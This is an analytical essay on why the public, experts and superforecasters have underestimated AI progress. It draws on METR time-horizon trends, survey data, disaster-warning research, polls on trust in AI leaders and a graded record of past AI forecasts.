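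A linear forecast needs a step size. According to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's o3 had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. The best horizon rose by roughly 70 minutes in the year after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

| Assumption about growth after April 2026 | Date of an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| It doubles every four months | February 2027 |
| It doubles every seven months | September 2027 |
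| It gains 70 minutes every year | Late 2031 |

The same arithmetic converts the survey's median dates into doubling times. If each date means mid-year, the superforecasters' median of 2028 implies a doubling about every 11 months, the experts' 2030 implies one about every 21 months, and the public's 2037 implies one about every four and a half years.

Much of this is already out of date. On May 8, the Mythos preview had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. The horizon would reach eight hours in late October 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in February 2027 if it doubled every seven.

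METR published a further update in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate. If it is 80%, the 80% horizon is well past eight hours. If it is 50%, the 80% horizon would be a little over seven hours, assuming it is about five and a half times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5. Either way, all three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026, which were between 3 and 3.5 hours, were almost certainly too low. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 is probably too late, and the public's forecast of 2037 may be too late by a decade.

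### Whether the bias explains the late dates

Exponential growth bias makes people's forecasts late, but it does not easily produce one as late as 2037. That forecast implies that the horizon would gain only about 35 minutes a year, half of what it gained in the year before the survey. Someone who expected it to keep gaining the same amount as in that year would have answered 2031.

People who average growth over a longer period could expect smaller gains. The horizon was close to zero in 2019 and grew by an average of about 13 minutes a year up to April 2026. At that pace, it would take another thirty years to reach eight hours. But the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, while this average would have given about 1 hour and 40 minutes.

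The survey results also differ from the Swiss ones. Schonger and Sele's students did badly when asked for a quantity and well when asked for a date, whereas LEAP's public respondents were close to the experts on the quantity and far behind them on the date. The comparison is rough, because the quantity question looked only eight months ahead, too short a time for linear and exponential growth to diverge much. Still, a theory that predicts trouble with quantities does not obviously explain why the public was so far behind the experts on the date.

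The experts' forecast of 2030 was also too late. Exponential growth bias may have contributed, since training in mathematics does not remove it, but people can underestimate AI progress without assuming linear growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. She started from about five hours and applied the long-run doubling time, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, then raised her forecast to 24 in case growth had sped up. Within weeks METR had estimated 12 hours for the next Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had accounted for exponential growth but expected each doubling to take longer.

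A group's median answers to two questions can also contradict each other even when no individual's answers do. In a panel of five, the median answer of 3 hours might come from someone who said 2028, while the median date of 2037 comes from someone who expected 4 hours. Comparing each person's two answers would show how many people contradicted themselves.

An experiment could test the bias on AI trends more directly. Researchers could tell all participants the current horizon and its doubling time, then have a random half work forward one doubling at a time, as Lammers and colleagues did with infections. If that half gave much earlier dates than the other half, the bias would be a large part of the explanation. If both halves still said 2037, the reason would probably be that they doubt the doubling will continue.

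### Whether AI progress will stay exponential

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that a levelling-off fits METR's data about as well as continued doubling does. They fitted the 50% horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

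Ge and colleagues also offered a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treated a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and its skill at step-by-step reasoning, which companies began training models to do in 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(t)\bigr)$$

Here $b$ is basic ability, $r$ is reasoning, and the two constants set how much each contributes. Reasoning is still climbing steeply while basic ability flattens, so their product keeps rising. In the fitted version, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to do so in June 2026. This forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then falls below it. To keep growth exponential, researchers would need another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

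The general case for caution is strong, because all real exponential growth eventually ends and the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential. But METR treats that resemblance as a reason not to fit sigmoids. It has seen no sign of slowing, and small changes in early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. METR was stating its general position, not replying directly to Ge and colleagues.

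The two sides also fit their curves differently. Ge and colleagues fit their simple sigmoid by minimizing errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons dominate the result. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a rise from one minute to two counts as much as a rise from one hour to two. The sigmoid had a much smaller error, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them. They wrote that they were offering a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal.

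Later measurements don't fit either version. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models released just before and after June 2025 had 50% horizons of roughly 1.5 and 2.3 hours, so the simple curve implies a ceiling between about three and four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that range in the same month the paper appeared, even at the bottom of its confidence interval.

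The two-part model is harder to refute, because its forecast does not diverge from METR's until July 2026. But in November METR still found exponential growth on tasks that a computer can check, and doubling times had been getting shorter. In the simplified model that Ge and colleagues analyse mathematically, they should get longer, because each ability that levels off stops contributing to growth. Some of the shortening came from METR (2026) replacing its set of tasks in January, which lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Both figures are still well below seven months. The model could fit these results if a new breakthrough has arrived, but it predicts very little if any continued growth can count as a breakthrough.

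Evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests faster growth, though outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, which moved the *AI 2027* team's forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, that the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

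The better argument against extrapolating now is that the trend may not reflect progress on all kinds of work. Companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. As Newsroom America explains, this works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and less well where success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Performance on checkable tasks could therefore keep doubling while other work improves much more slowly.

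There is some evidence of such a gap. Naam reports an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, reconstructed from other test scores rather than measured by METR. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A single test like this shows that models still fall short, but not how quickly they are catching up.

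Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more fundamental objection that no measure of AI ability has units like a thermometer's degrees, which each mark the same increase in heat. Whether progress looks exponential therefore depends on the measure. If METR plotted the number of doublings instead of the number of hours, the same models would appear to improve in a straight line. People who doubt that AI is improving rapidly may be thinking of ordinary jobs, where METR's hours are a poor guide. But LEAP's question was about METR's own measure, so this objection does not justify the public's answer of 2037.

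## Why superintelligence sounds like fiction

Someone can work through every doubling correctly and still not believe the result. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It probably got more attention than any other warning of its kind, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that such warnings made the public more interested in regulation, and attributes this to psychology.

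Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports what the doubters themselves said. The research group asked Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. About 31% disagreed, some of them for several reasons:

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
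| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for instance because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of these people objected to the comparison with nuclear war and may have thought superintelligence was possible. But many of those who answered "not yet" seemed to think that AI's weakness in 2023 settled the matter and that they didn't need to ask how long it would last.

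### Nothing like it has happened before

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds strange, without weighing the evidence for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described it in an early essay. The less an event resembles what usually happens, the less likely it seems. The heuristic is usually right, since eggs do not unscramble themselves and dead people do not come back to life.

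Yudkowsky gives three situations in which the habit fails. Someone may know the underlying law and use it to calculate that a helium balloon will rise, even though most objects fall. Someone may have abstract evidence, such as statistics, that ought to outweigh a rule of thumb. Or the rule of thumb may stop holding over the period in question, as he thinks many do over fifty years. In 1913, Lee de Forest told investors that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic before many years, and his accusers called the claim absurd and evidence of fraud.

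The habit of dismissing claims that sound absurd may fail for forecasts of superintelligence, and people can't easily tell when it has failed them. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, asks how to avoid the mistake of a man who rejects evolution because it seems obvious to him that monkeys can't turn into humans. Alexander considers it a cop-out to rely on other people to correct the mistake.

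Yudkowsky also suspects that people react more strongly when a strange claim comes with a request. For example, someone who says he saw a little blue man in the street seems odd, but he becomes a threat if he wants your wallet so that the little blue man can bring you gold. Forecasts of superintelligence often come with a request for investment or new laws. But Yudkowsky's essay supports these ideas with examples rather than experiments.

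Disaster researchers have much more evidence on a related tendency called normalcy bias, in which people read the first signs of a disaster as part of an ordinary day. *The Process of Human Behavior in Fires* (Kuligowski, 2009) reviews studies of how people in burning buildings notice a cue, interpret it, decide what to do and then act. They repeat this sequence with each new piece of information, and at first they tend to conclude that nothing bad is happening and they needn't act. People who have heard many false alarms, or who feel safe in the building, are less likely to recognize a fire.

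Lack of precedent makes this worse. Residents interviewed in *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods* had never seen a flood on that scale, and some thought they would be safe on the roof. The managers found such a flood just as hard to imagine. Some departments stayed put and stacked sandbags, which may have reassured onlookers. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) describes a similar finding from earlier research, that people on flood plains prepare for losses up to the size of the floods they remember. He infers that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction, which nobody has experienced.

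Living through a mild disaster can mislead people about risk as much as never having experienced one. According to *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, California residents who came through the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake without much damage tended to assume that the aftershocks would be harmless too. Many people have now lived through several years of startling AI news without much change in their own lives, and they could easily assume that further AI progress won't affect them much either.

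Knowing about a danger also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. *Can nudges save lives?* describes a campaign in Hiroshima Prefecture after a landslide killed 75 people in 2014. By 2018, 57.2% of residents had checked their shelters and evacuation routes, up from 13.2% in 2015. Yet only 0.74% of people evacuated during the heavy rains of 2018, though many of the others may have been in no danger. The near dates that people give in surveys about AI may lead to just as little action.

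People sometimes do more than officials advise. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised, and 83% of those who left gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Mileti and Peek (2000) conclude in *The social psychology of public response to warnings* that people usually respond to a warning by looking for confirmation. People ring relatives, turn on the news and check whether the neighbours are packing. It is hard to convince them that a flood is coming when the weather is sunny.

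The comparison with AI is loose, because most of these warnings concerned physical dangers close at hand, whereas AI forecasts leave people years to look for confirmation. But Americans do seem to expect AI to follow precedent in its effect on jobs. In a YouGov poll for the Economist from May 29 to June 1, 2026, 54% agreed that AI would change jobs in the same way as earlier technologies. The statement was Sam Altman's, but YouGov did not say so. Even more, 65%, agreed with a remark by Google's Sundar Pichai that AI would open up new ways of doing things that people cannot yet imagine, so many people apparently hold both views.

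### The influence of films

Most Americans have seen a film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of the films on a list that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Films like these could make superintelligence more believable, because people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily recall an example. They could also make it less believable by leading people to treat the idea as entertainment.

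Detailed stories are often more convincing than they should be. Yudkowsky describes an experiment from the early 1980s with two groups of professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. Similarly, a month-by-month story like *AI 2027* may convince people more than a date alone would, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

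But people can picture a future clearly without expecting it. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in science or engineering, and asked separately what they could imagine and what they thought would happen. The students found terrible futures easy to describe. About a third used a film as shorthand, and one answered "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare and more security. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so its images had reached many students who don't seek them out.

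When the students considered what they really expected, they thought milder versions of the films' problems could happen, but they didn't usually treat the films themselves as predictions. This may be the most important effect of fiction on forecasts. People who are used to toning down what they see in films may also tone down a forecast that resembles one, whatever evidence comes with it.

An American experiment found that mentioning science fiction had little effect on most people's opinions of autonomous weapons. Political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, who describe the experiment in Good Authority, surveyed 1,000 people. Neither calling the weapons "killer robots" nor asking about science fiction films first made a significant difference to opposition. People who had seen a lot of these films were more opposed, especially if they were asked about the films first. Carpenter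 and Young did not measure whether people thought a forecast was realistic.

There is little direct evidence that films make people dismiss superintelligence. The 2.9% in Rethink Priorities' survey comes to about ten people, one of whom thought that those who worry "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Others may have had the same reaction without mentioning or noticing it. Still, the students' answers suggest that films influence how people picture superintelligence more than whether they believe in it.

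### Judging AI by the tools at hand

One of Rethink Priorities' respondents could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably, and concluded that dangerous AI was not close. Most people can't test a company's best model, so they have little evidence beyond their own recent experience with assistants and chatbots.

In YouGov's May–June poll, more Americans rated AI's thinking and reasoning as worse than humans' than rated it as equal or better:

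| Group | AI is worse | About the same | AI is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 21% | 17% |
| Under 45 | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| 45 and older | 47% | 17% | 14% |
| Republicans | 43% | 24% | 18% |

Democrats and independents leaned more clearly towards "worse". Seven weeks later, the result had reversed in YouGov's July poll, where 33% said AI was better at thinking than the average person, 25% said it was about the same and 29% said it was worse. AI was improving over those weeks, but the change in wording from "humans" to "the average person" probably matters more, because "humans" can bring to mind the cleverest people.

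The July poll also asked whether AI was better or worse than people at different kinds of question. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% thought it was better and 18% thought it was worse. The split was 33% to 28% on complex reasoning and 25% to 37% on creativity. On all three, people who use AI a lot rated it more highly than those who rarely or never do. Experience may have changed their minds, or they may use AI a lot because they already thought well of it. YouGov did not compare users of free chatbots with users of the most advanced models, so its figures can't show whether access to a better model makes people more impressed.

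Even a good model can give a casual user the wrong idea because its abilities are so uneven. Among people, abilities tend to go together. Someone who can find a hidden flaw in a bank's software can almost certainly count the letters in a word, so getting the letters wrong would be a reason to doubt their work on the software. Current models have what Morris (2026), in *VET*, calls "jagged spikes and valleys", with strengths and weaknesses distributed very differently from those of humans. Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, warns that people who see AI do one task well will trust it with others that it does badly. People make the opposite mistake when they catch a chatbot in a silly error and decide that it can't do serious mathematics.

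Ordinary use also hides progress. Someone who asks for recipes and birthday messages got good answers two years ago and gets good answers today. If the newest model can also do a week's worth of programming, she won't learn that from her conversations with it.

People can have a low opinion of today's AI and still think it is moving fast. In the same poll in which 43% rated AI's thinking below that of humans, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. But some doubts would remain however much AI improved. When asked about a statement from a papal encyclical, 83% agreed that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. A person could agree with the pope and still expect superintelligence, which is defined by what AI can do, not what it feels. However, higher test scores won't change the mind of someone who thinks real intelligence requires feelings.

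### Reasons to want the forecasts to be wrong

Anyone who really expected superintelligence by 2030 might have to rethink a mortgage, a law degree or whether to have children, which is a strong reason to hope the forecast is wrong. Motivated cognition is psychologists' term for working to justify a conclusion one prefers. Research that Yudkowsky reviews suggests that people demand stronger evidence for unwelcome conclusions than for welcome ones. This research covers reasoning in general, so applying it to AI is an inference.

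YouGov's results are weak evidence of such wishful thinking. In the May–June poll, 37% expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally and 35% a negative one. For the economy, the figures were 17% and 41%. People may accept that AI will disrupt other people's plans while assuming their own are safe. But YouGov has found the same pattern on many other subjects, and people who find a chatbot useful at work have an ordinary reason to be more optimistic about themselves than about the country.

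Other answers in the poll don't fit well with the theory of motivated disbelief. The poll found that 41% expect AI to harm the economy, a share that should be far lower if people refused to believe bad news about AI. Adults under 45 have more of their careers left for AI to upset, yet they rate its abilities higher than older people do. Half of Americans disagreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 22% agreed, but people can reject that claim for good reasons as well as for comfort. Motivated disbelief about AI is plausible and may matter a lot for some people, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that people judge AI by what they have seen.

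### When doubt is sensible

Most predictions of sudden transformation have failed, and someone who can't check the evidence for a new one has good reason to start from that record. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents had written a research paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that "here we are 39 years later". (How well AI forecasters in particular have done is a separate matter.)

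Yudkowsky argues that over the past few centuries, people who called predictions absurd would have done better to say "I don't know". A commenter on his essay objected that he was counting strange things that had happened and ignoring strange predictions that had not come true. Another quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

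A little arithmetic shows what Yudkowsky's claim would require. Suppose a scoffer gives every absurd-sounding prediction a 1% chance, while someone who admits ignorance always says 50%. A standard way to score them is by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If a share $f$ of the predictions come true, the two tie when

$$f \ln 0.01 + (1-f)\ln 0.99 = \ln 0.5$$

which gives $f \approx 0.15$. The scoffer therefore wins unless more than about one absurd-sounding prediction in seven comes true, and the real share is probably lower than that. But she can still be far too confident. If one in ten comes true, a person who says 10% each time does clearly better, giving each set of ten outcomes about four times the probability that the scoffer does. So the record supports a low starting probability for superintelligence within a few years, but not one close to zero.

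The more careful doubters accept that AI is useful but expect change to be slow. Morris calls this view "AI Normalcy" and cites as an example the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to spread and raise productivity. Self-driving cars support their view. By Morris's account, the cars already have a better safety record than human drivers, but regulation, infrastructure and public distrust have kept them to a few cities. Someone could have correctly predicted this slow spread even while doubting that the technology would work.

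News should change a doubter's mind when it would be much more likely if the forecasts were right than if they were wrong. She can update by multiplying her starting odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods. If she starts by giving the forecasts a 5% chance of being right, her odds are 1 to 19. News that is four times as likely if the forecasts are right raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%, and a second, independent piece of equally strong news raises them to 16 to 19, or about 46%.

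By this test, a chief executive's prediction counts for little, since he would probably make it either way. A voice assistant that mishears a text message also counts for little, because forecasts of rapid progress in coding and research don't imply that dictation will work. Morris gives better evidence against the slow view, noting that AI has solved long-standing problems in mathematics and that Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it could find so many critical security flaws. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company whose model produced it. Such results should raise a doubter's estimate of what AI can do, but they are weaker evidence of how soon it will change her job. Hiring in occupations like her own would be a better guide to that.

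Disaster research suggests that people respond to evidence of this kind. According to Kuligowski, they are more likely to recognize a fire when the signs are numerous, consistent and unambiguous, and when they hear of it from officials or people they know. Mileti and Peek found that unexplained false alarms can weaken responses to later warnings, but that a good explanation can leave people more alert than before.

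## Whether people trust the forecasters

Most people can't check a forecast of superintelligence, so they judge the forecasters instead. They can ask what the forecasters gain if people believe them, how earlier predictions turned out, and whether other experts agree.

### What the forecasters stand to gain

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such a warning can be true and still help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends it to. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and want to believe they are buying something extraordinarily powerful. Serazio argues that a technology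 capable of ending civilization sounds that powerful, and so sounds capable of routine office work too. The warnings come at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public.

Other critics object to the warnings for reasons largely unrelated to sales. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher, yet hardly any of the coverage examined where his claims came from. Ball has a point, since someone can be good at training models without knowing how they will change the world.

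The advertising argument fits chief executives better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his job, or Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. It also doesn't explain why people gave the same warnings before there was much to sell. Ball himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from 2014. And days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the leading American companies to slow down together, which would be a strange way to win customers. (A cynic might answer that a joint slowdown suits whichever companies are ahead.)

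About half of US adults think AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% think the leaders say it as marketing, to make their products seem more powerful or important. These figures come from a Public First poll of 2,064 adults, conducted for Politico on September 13–15, about a week after Coxon's resignation, and reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) calls the doubters "a loud minority" and concludes that the public largely believes what AI leaders say, which goes too far because people can think a speaker is sincere but mistaken.

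Most Americans do not trust these leaders, however. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% "not at all" and 29% "not so much"), and only 3% had a lot. Even if the 26% who suspected marketing in the other poll all distrusted the leaders, roughly 48% of Americans or more would distrust them without dismissing their warnings as a stunt. That estimate combines two different polls, but Quinnipiac's own results lead to a similar conclusion. They show that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% were both concerned and distrustful.

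These attitudes are compatible, because trusting a company's leaders usually means expecting them to behave well. Someone who thinks they are reckless has more reason to believe them when they say they might build something dangerous, but would probably be more doubtful of a promise that AI will soon cure cancer. Neither poll asked about dates, so the results don't show how people react when an executive predicts AGI by 2030.

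People trust AI researchers more than AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 69% included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, along with international bodies, among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. Far fewer included AI companies and their leaders. The institute is itself a nonprofit that gives such guidance. Asked who should decide the direction of advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organizations first and national government agencies a very close second.

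People who trust AI researchers more than company leaders are likely to expect slower progress, because surveys of researchers have produced much later dates for human-level AI than company leaders give. Over the past two years, that expectation would have misled them.

### The record of AI forecasts

AI's reputation for broken promises goes back to its first decade. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

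Such predictions hurt the field when governments compared them with results. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's research council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and Britain then cut funding at all but a few universities. American military funders also lost patience. Researchers came to call these periods of reduced funding "AI winters", and even in the 2000s some avoided the words "artificial intelligence" for fear of sounding like dreamers. But those who lost faith were mainly funders and other scientists. When Zhang and Dafoe surveyed the American public in 2018, people still expected human-level machines within about ten years, despite the failures of the 1960s.

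Famous predictions still miss. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public claims. By August, it had marked four of the five settled ones as wrong:

- Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists
- Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
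- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

An anonymous site that uses AI models to check its verdicts graded only one of five claims a success: Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That score is weak evidence of forecasters' accuracy because the site chose the claims for being loud. Its grading rules can also be debatable. Geoffrey Hinton had said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but the site graded him on how many radiologists had jobs. Their number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, which shows that AI had not replaced them but doesn't measure how well it reads scans.

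Systematic studies of forecasts find the opposite error. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI results that later happened:

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
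| The score AI reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A general advance in language models would raise all four scores together, so these results are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. But the forecasters were not simply cautious about technology, because they were too optimistic about clean energy. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

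Experts continued to underestimate AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a test of very hard programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the jump was less dramatic than it looks, because GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, only two more than earlier models had solved between them.

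In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the previous 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd calculates that people would have forecast well if they had expected what company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

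The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians could take several years to validate the result. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

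AI companies' revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

In other respects, *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. At the revised rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 months in reality. Todd considers this one of the most accurate records, and it compares well with an apparent error of 28 years.

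Todd has his own reasons to stress underestimates of AI progress, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for company hype. Many of his examples are test scores, where AI improves fastest. He also notes that forecasters who expected no large effect on jobs or economic growth by now were right. Someone who cares mainly about her job could therefore reasonably conclude from the same 18 months that the enthusiasts had exaggerated.

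Some forecasts of AI test scores were close to the results. Epoch AI analyzed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly followers of an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too high on a test of fixing software and too low on a test of hacking. But even this group underestimated AI sales, expecting the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, about half the real figure. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

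Recent accuracy doesn't show who is right about superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risks were all close to zero. Similarly, in Epoch AI's sample, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The record is good evidence that progress on tests has exceeded most expectations, but weaker evidence about the final steps of a forecast like *AI 2027*, which nobody has yet been able to score.

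The public is also likely to remember forecasters' record as worse than it is. When Musk names a year and the year passes, anyone can see that he was wrong. Few people will notice if a researcher who said 2054 was also wrong, because reporters seldom check forecasts whose dates are still decades away. As Rode and Fischbeck (2021) observe in *Apocalypse now?*, a study of climate forecasts, people can only ever see a prediction of human extinction fail, because nobody would be left to credit the forecaster if it came true.

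### False alarms

A series of missed dates could make people ignore a later warning that is correct. Tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about three in four American warnings are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place.

Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences such as storm strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio, a large but not unusual difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

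Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. Yet a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action after a warning, or how common they thought false alarms were. People generally believed the warnings were more accurate than they are. Surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act.

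*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) may explain part of the conflict. In its regional survey, people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter after an imaginary warning. Their views of the system's accuracy depended partly on real errors and partly on their own knowledge and backgrounds. On this account, a false alarm does harm only if people notice it and hold it against the agency. This doesn't explain why Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false alarms acted more often. Their participants were also describing their own behavior, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths.

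Forecasters may lose more trust by missing a disaster than by raising a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) compares several volcanic crises. In 1976 officials evacuated the area around La Soufrière in the Caribbean. The feared eruption never came, but later judges considered the decision justified. Officials who failed to warn people before the eruptions of Ontake in Japan (2014) and Whakaari in New Zealand (2019) faced lasting criticism. If people judge AI forecasters the same way, those who said "not for decades" stand to lose more trust if they are wrong than those who said 2027.

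The volcano study also finds that people lose trust fastest when they hear an alert as a yes-or-no prediction that keeps failing. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports experiments in which people trusted a warning more when it gave the chance of a tornado than when it simply marked an area on a map. If 2028 passes without the predicted advance, a forecaster who said "a 30% chance by 2028" should therefore keep more trust than one who just said "2028".

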